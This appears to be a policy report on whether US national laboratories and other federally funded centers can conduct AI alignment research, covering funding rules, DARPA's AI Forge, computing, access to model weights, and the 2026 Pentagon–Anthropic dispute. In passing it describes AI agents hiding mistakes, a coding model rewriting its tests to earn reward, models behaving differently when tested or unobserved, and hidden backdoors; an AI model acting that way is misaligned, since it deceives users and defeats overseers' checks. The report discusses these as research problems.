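A center's agreement with its sponsor defines its purpose, and the sponsor approves tasks within that purpose. Gallo reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, expects the sponsor's approval of annual research plans to keep a center within its mission. The Department of Defense must approve every task at its centers before it goes on contract. Congress limits how many staff years the department can buy from its centers each year. Defense officials told the auditors in 2018 that demand was far above the limit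 and that some work had to wait for later years. An alignment project for the department at the Software Engineering Institute would therefore displace other work that a military office wanted.

The limit on staff years does not cover work that Defense centers do for other agencies. CAISI, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, could pay the Software Engineering Institute for alignment research without using any of the military's staff years. Federal rules allow this when private firms cannot supply the capability.

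The national laboratories also do much work for outsiders, including companies. The Department of Energy permits this when private facilities are inadequate, but a laboratory's contractor may not answer another agency's request for proposals, so the laboratory usually has to wait for the agency to approach it. At laboratories under the department's Office of Science, outside work that exceeds 20 percent of the operating budget triggers an in-depth review.

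Suppose a scientist at Lawrence Livermore wants to study whether AI research agents hide their mistakes from their users. The laboratory could take on the project in four ways.

| Who pays | Who must agree | Where the project could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's own program | An office in the Department of Energy or NNSA | No office has the subject among its tasks |
| Another federal agency | That agency and the Department of Energy | Universities or private firms could do the work, or the agency runs a competition that the laboratory cannot enter |
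| A company, alone or jointly | The company and the Department of Energy | The company keeps its weights to itself, or hires a private evaluator |
| The laboratory's discretionary funds | The laboratory's management | Reviewers prefer other proposals, or the project is too large or too long |

### The laboratories' discretionary funds

The discretionary funding route needs the fewest outside approvals, and Los Alamos used it for its biology experiment with ChatGPT. The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025) lets the Secretary of Energy authorize up to 6 percent of the department's funding for its contractor-run laboratories to go to laboratory-directed research. Another section requires the secretary to give each weapons laboratory between 5 and 7 percent of its national security money for such research. The 6 and 7 percent limits are hard to reconcile,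 but no laboratory went above 6 percent in fiscal year 2025.

A laboratory funds its discretionary research by adding a uniform charge to its other work, including work for outside customers. At Los Alamos, the charge raises about $55,000 on $1 million of work. The shares and averages below are calculated from totals in the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

| Laboratory | Outside work, share of costs | Discretionary research ($ million) | Projects | Average per project |
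|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 29% | 265.4 | 536 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | 7% | 227.3 | 443 | $513,000 |
| Livermore | 15% | 176.8 | 247 | $716,000 |
| Oak Ridge | 17% | 65.4 | 217 | $301,000 |
| Pacific Northwest | 27% | 47.4 | 229 | $207,000 |
| Argonne | 10% | 34.2 | 191 | $179,000 |
| Berkeley | 12% | 29.3 | 121 | $242,000 |
| All 17 national laboratories | 17% | 1,006.8 | 2,648 | $380,000 |

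The three weapons laboratories spend two thirds of the money. They are also the laboratories most likely to hold a classified model.

The Department of Energy loosened its rules for laboratory-directed research in August 2026. Under *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), its local offices approve a laboratory's general plan at least every five years and no longer have to approve each project before work begins. The laboratory picks projects through its own scientific or management review, and a significant number of them should come from individual researchers or small teams. The change partly answers a 2013 complaint by three research institutes from across the political spectrum (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation) that a long chain of officials was approving and double-checking decisions that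 belonged to research teams.

The Livermore scientist would have to show that the project was at the forefront of its field and relevant to the department's missions. That should be easy, since the laboratories are building research agents and need to know whether the agents' results are reliable. The limits on size and time are harder to meet, because projects are normally small and last no more than 36 months. At the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, projects must also compete again every year, and unspent money does not carry over, according to Jefferson Lab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development*.

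The order also forbids a laboratory to use these funds to expand a task that a customer already pays for. If NNSA were paying for a weapons test of a model, the laboratory could not use discretionary money to expand the test. It would need a separate alignment project with its own goals, and that project could not depend on other money to reach them, except in joint agreements with companies and a few other cases. The laboratory can buy general-purpose equipment with these funds only if the project clearly needs it and the laboratory does not already have it.

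These rules suit a first study but not a permanent group. Three years of funding at Livermore's average would total about $2.1 million, enough for a few people to test a method on open models. A permanent group would have to keep inventing new projects or find a sponsor.

### Mission creep and the decline of basic research

Congress has worried for decades about centers taking on work outside their original purpose, which critics call mission creep. In 1995, a task force on the future of the Department of Energy's laboratories warned that their skills did not entitle them to expand into fields that universities or companies already cover well. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Department of Defense from creating new centers, so a new defense center for alignment research would need a change in the law. The Department of Commerce faces no such ban, which is one reason the proposed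 National AI Laboratory would belong there.

Private contractors also complain that federal law exempts the centers from the usual competition for contracts. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, said in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of the centers' work was unjustified. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, argues that companies now do systems engineering as well as the centers do. But it accepts that the centers have laboratories and test facilities that neither the government nor private contractors can match. The Defense Business Board, another advisory panel, concluded in 2016 that companies could supply most of the technical services, but that the centers should keep some work because it involved conflicts of interest or confidential information.

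By these standards, an official would struggle to justify moving alignment research into a center today. Companies such as Goodfire and nonprofits such as METR already do this research, and researchers can buy access to most of the strongest models. The move would be much easier to justify if the government classified those models, because few outsiders could then do the work. The contracting rules therefore favor starting a program only after the models are classified, although the program would need years to hire people and develop its methods.

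A slower shift from basic to applied research may matter more for alignment, which is an unsolved problem. Gallo shows that basic research fell from 38 to 21 percent of the centers' federally funded work between fiscal years 2007 and 2024, while applied research rose from 25 to 40 percent. The rest, development of new products and systems, hardly changed.

Basic research seeks understanding without a particular use in view, while applied research starts from a practical aim. NNSA could ask for a filter that recognizes questions about building nuclear weapons and know within a year whether it had one. It could not reasonably order a reliable test for hidden aims in AI models by a set date, because nobody knows whether any current approach will produce one. A team might spend two years showing that a promising method fails on stronger models. That result would be useful to other researchers,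 but a manager who had promised the sponsor a working tool would have nothing to deliver.

Basic research has declined as a share of the centers' spending, but 21 percent of $31 billion is still about $6.5 billion, far more than anyone spends on alignment research. Some alignment work is also applied, such as building a monitor that stops an agent when it exceeds its permissions. A center with a strong applied culture could do that well. It would be more likely to neglect why the agent learned to exceed its permissions, a question a sponsor can postpone as long as the monitor seems to work.

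### Who got the assignment in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, which overlap with alignment. It assigned this work to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Staff at IAPS welcomed this and noted that the plan also includes the three subjects in the government's forthcoming strategy for AI research.

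The Department of Energy has smaller parts in the plan. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon is to coordinate with it and other agencies on AI hackathons, where outside experts try to find faults in AI systems. The department and the National Science Foundation are also to invest in places to test AI for agriculture, transportation, health care and other industries, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, but neither task is alignment research.

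DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out how the agency will carry out its assignment and lists 15 research challenges for a program of the same name. DARPA and its partners took some of the ideas from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They will revise the list every six months. Several of the challenges are plainly alignment research. One is to build models that recognize when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. Another is to build secure containers for agents whose learned goals may differ from their operator's. A third is to develop evaluations that probe for deception and still work when a model learns that it is being tested.

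The government therefore already treats alignment as a national security subject and pays for research on it, but the program excludes the centers. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, says in *About AI Forge* that only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and other FFRDCs may not take part, even as subcontractors to a university. Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are listed as participants, but the centers they run, the Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory, cannot join them. The program's government sponsors include the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the intelligence community's research agency, but not the Department of Energy.

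GovSignals gives no reason for the exclusion. DARPA may simply want to draw university researchers into national security work, or may think the centers' special access would give them an unfair advantage over universities. Either would be reasonable. But one of the challenges concerns how to judge AI systems that do science better than human experts, and the proposed containers are partly meant for an "AI scientist" that goes wrong. The national laboratories most need this research because they are building such systems for the Genesis Mission, which is a separate program. They also have the chemists and physicists who could tell whether an agent's result was true.

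The awards are modest. In the first cycle, universities could request up to $1.5 million for 12 months, plus separate funding for computing and access to company models. *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge* had suggested a wider range, from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Universities must normally release their results under permissive open-source licenses. The program's website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so it is too early to judge the research. The challenges will change every six months, so DARPA could change who is eligible.

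The Department of Energy's *Funding by Appropriation by Site* sorts the Office of Science's money by broad field, so it doesn't show whether a laboratory funds alignment research. At Argonne, for instance, the president's request for fiscal year 2026 raised computing research from $226.0 million to $233.1 million while cutting the laboratory's total from $652.6 million to $587.1 million. The computing figure could include an alignment project. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* compared five research agencies, including Energy, and found that only the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health received increases for 2026.

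When Congress has given the laboratories new money specifically for AI, it has asked for more capable models. CSIS points out that the 2025 budget law calls for "self-improving AI models," meaning that discoveries made with one model would help train the next. A laboratory could make a sound argument that this cycle needs alignment research, because errors or unwanted behavior could pass from one model to its successor. But it would have to persuade an official whose instructions are to speed up science. A laboratory would face the same difficulty with the Genesis Mission, and Congress has already turned down much of the money the mission's managers wanted for next year.

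### Pay and people

The centers are free of federal pay limits, but they could afford only a few people at AI company rates and would have to staff most of a team with people who accept much less. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that senior researchers at AI companies earn at least five times the maximum for most government employees. If that means the limit on ordinary federal salaries, which is just under $200,000, a senior researcher costs about $1 million a year, more than Livermore spends on an average discretionary project. The Software Engineering Institute's whole budget is about $186,000 per employee by the Federation's figures, and it has to cover buildings and computers as well as salaries.

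Some would, in return for the freedom to publish that the Federation hopes a new center could offer. A weapons laboratory can offer less of that freedom, since its staff could not discuss their findings about a classified model. Most of them would also have to be US citizens. The university program is more flexible about citizenship. Foreign researchers can join AI Forge teams with approval, although only citizens and permanent residents can lead them.

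No one seems to publish how many machine learning researchers each center has, or how many have worked on alignment. The best public sign of what the weapons laboratories can do is Chandler, the model that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia train together. Its developers have retrained, or at least begun to retrain, open models with up to 70 billion weights across separate sites, which takes considerable engineering skill. People with that skill could learn to train an undesirable behavior into a model and then look for it. But choosing informative alignment experiments takes experience that building Chandler does not require.

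The laboratories could get that experience from outside specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends research agreements between interpretability experts and government agencies and laboratories. A university specialist might spend two days a week with a Los Alamos team, and the laboratory would not have to match a company salary. This arrangement would work immediately for open models. For classified models, the specialist would need a clearance, and the university would lose part of the specialist's time to work that students could not see.

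### Computers

The laboratories own some of the fastest computers in the world, but they built them mainly for simulation. El Capitan, Livermore's classified machine, performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard test for supercomputers. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which such machines do several times faster, so suppose it could manage 10^19. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and training one at that threshold would take:

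10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The four-month estimate assumes that the whole machine does nothing else and never stops. The weapons program would not give up its main computer for that long, and the largest commercial models probably need several times as much computing. A laboratory cannot train a frontier model on its present machines without giving up much of its other work.

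Most alignment research does not require large-scale computing, which is why the Federation of American Scientists budgets only millions of dollars a year for computing at its proposed laboratory. Looking inside a model while it answers questions takes far less computing than training it. Retraining an existing model to plant a behavior takes more, but the laboratories already do this with Chandler.

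Computing is scarcer for classified work. A classified model can run only on a classified machine, where the team would compete with weapons simulations for time. Unlike a team studying open models, it could not rent extra capacity from an ordinary cloud service. Old buildings may add to the problem, since new AI computers need a lot of power and cooling, and in 2024 the government rated nearly 40 percent of the Department of Energy's facilities as substandard or inadequate.

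### Access to weights and to training

With a copy of the finished weights, researchers can study what a model does and, if they have permission to examine it, how it does it. They often cannot tell from the weights how the model came to behave that way, which is a central question for preventing the behavior in the next model.

DARPA distinguishes two ways that training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the training rewards the wrong thing. If a coding model earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests, it may learn to rewrite the tests. In goal misgeneralization, the model learns a rule that works in training but fails in a new situation. Suppose a model is trained to get a supervisor's approval before it deletes files, and every supervisor in the training examples has "admin" in their username. The model may have learned to seek approval from supervisors, or from anyone with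 "admin" in their username. Both rules give the same results in training, so the developers would not notice the difference until someone who was not a supervisor used such a username.

To find out when the model picked up the wrong rule, a researcher would test versions saved at intervals during training. If the habit first appears in the sixth version, the researcher can look at the examples the model saw between the fifth and sixth, change the usernames in them, and train again from the fifth version. If the habit does not appear, those examples were probably the cause. This test requires the saved versions, the training data, the company's training software and enough computing to repeat part of the run, so a researcher with only the finished weights could not do it.

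No public agreement gives a center the saved versions or training data of a commercial frontier model. OpenAI has promised both to some outside groups that it chose itself, but staff at Los Alamos appear to use its o3 model only as a chatbot. According to GovSignals, researchers in the first cycle of the university program use company models through cloud services rather than on their own computers, so they may not get the weights at all.

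The laboratories have a complete record of the training they do on Chandler, because they choose the data and can save the model after every round in which they average its three copies. They could follow how a new behavior appears as the model learns from weapons documents, and whether averaging spreads a behavior from one laboratory's copy to the others. They have no such record of the model's earlier training, which Meta and Nvidia did before releasing the weights. For problems that occur in small models, the laboratories could study the ones that some research groups publish with their training data and saved versions. For behavior that appears only in the strongest models, a center would need a company's cooperation or a law requiring it.

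### Which limit comes first

Government rules are not much of an obstacle to an alignment project that needs only one or two scientists and an open model. A laboratory can approve the project itself, its discretionary funds are large enough, and the computing is affordable. If few such projects exist, the most likely reasons are that few laboratory scientists know alignment research well enough to propose one, or that reviewers prefer physics.

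The centers' first obstacle to running a program with dozens of people is that they lack a sponsor. The government has identified the research it wants but has given it to an agency that excludes the centers. More money alone would not change this, because the Department of Energy would spend it on its existing missions. Higher pay would not help much without jobs to fill. By contrast, when a president told the department to use AI for science, it moved quickly and found the money, partners and staff along the way.

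If a sponsor did give the order, access would probably be the next limit. With a generous budget, the sponsor could hire people within a year or two and buy computers, but it could not buy a company's training records if the company refused to sell them. The program could start with open models and Chandler, but it could study the most important questions only after a developer agreed to share more.

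A laboratory director can start alignment research now with discretionary funds. Ten projects at Livermore's average size would cost about $7 million a year, or 4 percent of the laboratory's discretionary research budget. After three years, the laboratory would have a trained team and some published work for a sponsor to judge.

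## Whether the centers can judge models independently

A center's team can act as a check on AI models only if it can report findings that powerful people don't want to hear. The team's government sponsor approves its work and can stop it. AI companies supply the models and could respond to a bad report by supplying fewer of them. The events of 2026 provide plenty of evidence of how a political dispute can disrupt safety work, but much less about pressure from companies.

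### The order to stop using Anthropic

In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to drop those too.

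About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Department of Defense, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply-chain risk" and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon formalized the label the following week. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) called the step unprecedented and noted that the rule was meant for threats from foreign adversaries.

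Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On March 6 an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that NNSA and Anthropic had built the nuclear classifier together only the previous August. Testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge requires using Claude, so the instruction, read literally, also stopped safety work.

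Federally funded laboratories did not know whether the ban covered them. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described compliance officers trying to decide whether summarizing papers or debugging code with Claude counted as indirect support for a military program. Some teams froze new uses of Claude or kept separate accounts for each contract. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped MITRE, which works for the military, from buying Claude even for its civilian work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the formal notice was much narrower and applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts.

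### What the courts and agencies did

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred agencies from enforcing the president's order or the Pentagon's label. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left every agency free to take any step that would have been lawful before the dispute, and it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

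On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by a Pentagon official. Before the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other company's "black box" model.

The Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld it 2–1 on September 25, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so a defense system that relied on the model might fail to act when the military needed it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to protect government systems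 from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

| Government action | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | District court: unlawful | Agencies may not enforce it |
| Pentagon label under a 2010 procurement law, with the ban on dealings | District court: unlawful | Blocked |
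| Pentagon label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Appeals court: lawful | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The agencies have since taken different approaches to Anthropic. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On October 27 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, agreed on a 40 percent discount on Claude for government users (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). On November 18 the administration urged the appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear it, because the court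 has reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

The Department of Energy kept using Claude. Its chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* in July that "everybody wants it" and that the department would wait to see how the lawsuits turned out. The department's list of AI projects showed that the Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest laboratories were testing Claude for programming. The phase-out would have ended in late August if the court had not intervened.

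It is unclear whether NNSA resumed its safety work with Anthropic. After the injunction, the president's order was no longer a valid reason for a pause. Anthropic was still contributing to the Genesis Mission in October, so its relations with the department had not broken down. But NNSA could lawfully have let the work lapse. The classifier may never have stopped, because it ran on Anthropic's computers and the company already had NNSA's list of warning signs. A pause would have done more harm to new work, such as red teaming later models and updating the list.

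### What the dispute did to safety work

The dispute was about whether the military could use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it stopped work at an agency that had no part in the negotiations. Nobody involved claimed anything was wrong with the nuclear tests. An alignment program at a national laboratory would have faced the same risk. Suppose a team at Livermore compared the strongest models from four companies every three months to see whether any behaved worse when it seemed to be unobserved. An order like the one in February would have immediately removed Claude from the comparison, whatever the team had found.

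The courts limited the damage fairly quickly, issuing an injunction four weeks after the order. But Lin was protecting Anthropic's right to speak, and a laboratory whose sponsor cancels a project would struggle to make a similar claim, because choosing the laboratory's work is the sponsor's job. On one of Anthropic's claims, Lin also ruled for the government where agencies had taken only interim measures, which suggests that a temporary pause is harder to challenge than a termination. A pause of a few months would be long enough to make a study of a frontier model out of date.

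The dispute also raised questions that a center with alignment expertise could have helped answer. The Pentagon warned in its memorandum that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that its behavior might "drift." The appeals court worried about restrictions trained into the model. A researcher could give Claude several thousand realistic and lawful military tasks, count how often it refuses, and check whether the refusals follow Anthropic's published restrictions or something undisclosed. Searching for a hidden trigger is harder, but alignment researchers are actively working on it.

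The government relied only on the four-page memorandum, not on any study of this kind. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

A Defense Department center would have been in a difficult position if the Pentagon had asked it to investigate, because Hegseth had said publicly that his decision was final. Finding Claude safe would have contradicted the center's sponsor, and Anthropic's supporters would have distrusted the opposite finding. The regulation requires a center to be objective, but it does not require the sponsor to request or publish the center's conclusions.

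The surviving label also causes a practical problem for outside checks on hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed four centers as assessors, all of which work mainly for the Department of Defense. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to treat the restrictions on Anthropic as still binding. If testing a model counts as using it, the four centers might need an exception before they could assess one of the world's strongest hacking models.

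### The NSA as author and judge of the cyber standard

Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA helps set the classified threshold of cyber capability and then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this weakens the framework, because nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. The director must consult three other officials before deciding, and two other agencies help develop the tests, but none of them could overrule him.

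Suppose a model counts as covered if it can break into eight of ten test networks, and a new model breaks into only seven because the testers gave it poor tools. The developer is happy with the result and has no reason to question it, and the testers have no particular reason to repeat a test they designed themselves. If a testing error had instead put the model over the threshold, the developer would probably complain. Errors that let a dangerous model through are therefore the least likely to be found, so an assessor who reran some of the tests would be most useful for models that narrowly passed.

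The NSA also has uses of its own for such models. Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, relays a Financial Times report from early June that the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks, and that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the agency to guide its use and adapt models. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which was then calling Anthropic a threat to national security. Lin cited the government's interest in Mythos as a reason to doubt the threat was genuine.

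An agency that wants strong hacking tools has reason to set the threshold low, because developers of covered models can offer the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else. It also has reason to stay on good terms with a company whose engineers help it run those tools. These incentives favor different decisions, and there is no evidence that either has affected one. But the threshold and the results are secret, so outsiders cannot check.

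Adding a center as an assessor would help only if it could disagree with the NSA. The Federation sees an advantage in its four candidates already working with the agencies responsible for the tests. These ties would save time, but the NSA sponsors one of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing. A center that depends on another agency for its contract, such as the Software Engineering Institute, would be better placed to report that the NSA had made a mistake.

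### CAISI and the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI was already in a weak position. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

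Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize CAISI's work, and that officials might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. They cited no case of either. But the arrangement's informality is itself a problem. If a law or published order had put CAISI under the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. When an adviser asks for a change by phone, there may be no record of the request.

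Defenders of the arrangement think that being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible. The Genesis Mission grew quickly once the president had ordered it, while CAISI has spent years on a budget that would pay for only a handful of senior researchers at company salaries. An independent office may have no effect on what the government does if nobody in the White House listens to it. But the office had stopped publishing its evaluations by the time of the request, so more money would mostly improve what the White House knows. Researchers and the public would benefit only if the office resumed publishing.

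Pressure on CAISI could also affect the national laboratories, which rely on Commerce, CAISI's parent department, to obtain the models they test for weapons dangers. If the White House decided that a company's model should not be tested, the laboratories might never receive it, even if no one ordered them not to test it.

A center's operator employs its staff, so a president cannot dismiss them as easily as the government dismissed CAISI's director. The staff's projects have much less protection, as NNSA's pause in March showed.

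### The laboratories as customers

The laboratories now rely on AI companies for their daily work. MeriTalk's *DOE’s AI Tools Could Deliver $74M in Annual Savings* reports that the Department of Energy's in-house AI service, Joulix, has 21,000 users across the department and its 17 laboratories. Joulix offers Claude and Google's Gemini, and the department is adding OpenAI's models.

A laboratory can be a customer of an AI company and still judge its models rigorously. If its scientists write simulation code with Claude, it has every reason to find out whether Claude conceals its mistakes. But the laboratory mainly needs the fault fixed, and it can often get that by telling the supplier privately. Other users learn about the problem only if the laboratory also publishes it, which benefits the laboratory much less than the fix does.

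After the dispute with Anthropic, the department set out to offer models from more companies so that it would not depend on one. This reduces each company's power over the laboratories as users, since staff who lost Claude could switch to Gemini. It does not help the laboratories as testers, because if OpenAI refused to provide its next model, studying Gemini would not show whether OpenAI's model was safe.

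A company has little control over tests of a model it has handed over. Evidence in Lin's court showed that Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude, change the model on the military's systems, or supervise the Pentagon's evaluations. Los Alamos runs its copy of o3 on an isolated computer, so OpenAI presumably cannot monitor its use either. Testers can therefore run an experiment the company would dislike without telling it first.

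A company has power over the centers because it decides whether to supply the next version of its model. Anthropic was willing to lose a contract worth up to $200 million over two restrictions, and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that felt as strongly about a damaging report could give up a laboratory's business, which is worth less. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can already limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. But companies also benefit from government testing, for example by gaining credibility with customers and regulators, and OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money for CAISI. A company is therefore less likely to withdraw completely than to withdraw gradually, by sending its models late or withholding the versions that testers most need.

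### Who can stop a paper

Whether a laboratory could publish an unwelcome finding also depends on the agreements it has signed. Laboratories and companies often do joint research under a cooperative research and development agreement. Federal law allows the parties to keep results secret for up to five years if the information would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the company produced it. That protection makes sense for a new battery material, but a company could try to extend it to a discovery about how its model behaves, by arguing that the finding reveals something about the model's training. The finding could then stay secret for up to five years, which is longer than most AI models so far have stayed on the market.

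Neither CAISI's early agreements with companies nor the White House's voluntary framework requires anyone to publish test results. A laboratory that tested a model under these arrangements might need permission to publish from both its sponsor and the developer, who would have different reasons to refuse.

Published research includes a few mildly unwelcome findings about partners' products. GPT-4o made mistakes in the Los Alamos biology experiment, and a Berkeley Lab scientist and his colleagues found weaker refusals in OpenAI models inside science agents. Neither finding threatened a product launch, and the models in the Los Alamos experiment were old by the time the paper appeared. These cases therefore do not show what would happen if a laboratory found a serious fault in a company's newest model a week before its release.

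A better agreement could deal with much of this in advance. It might give the company 30 days to identify trade secrets in a draft and ask for those details to be removed, but not the conclusion. It could also let the laboratory keep a copy of the model after publication, so the company could not prevent a follow-up study by withdrawing access. OpenAI and Anthropic might accept such terms more readily from a government laboratory than from a university, because the laboratory can protect the weights better.

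### How far the FFRDC rules help

Defenders of FFRDCs argue that they are independent mainly because a center must be free of conflicts of interest, has a long contract, and does not depend on money from the companies whose products it assesses. The rules on conflicts and funding protect fairly well against company influence, since a center cannot earn a fee by approving a model.

The argument from funding is weaker for the national laboratories, because they share in the companies' donations to the Genesis Mission. The donations don't pay for safety evaluations, and a laboratory could assign an evaluation to people who use none of the donated equipment. But its director would know that a critical report on Nvidia's or OpenAI's products might affect next year's pledges. The Department of Energy could reduce the problem by paying for safety evaluations entirely from its own budget, as Los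 Alamos did with its biology experiment.

Long contracts protect the centers from the government less than they seem to. An operator can expect to keep a center for five years or more, so one unpopular report is unlikely to close it. The sponsor can still cancel the project that produced the report, decline to fund another, or decide that the results should stay secret. A center must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and often has no other source of money, so a long relationship can make its staff more careful not to embarrass the people they work with.

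The centers would find it easier to judge models independently if they had more than one sponsor. In the fall of 2026, the Pentagon was excluding Claude while the Department of Energy was letting laboratory staff use it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Bloomberg that the government and Anthropic were "in tune together" (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). If a defense center and an Energy laboratory had both been studying Claude's behavior, the laboratory could probably have continued after the defense center had to stop. A president can still give every agency the same order, as Trump did in February, and Anthropic had to sue to restore the laboratories' access.
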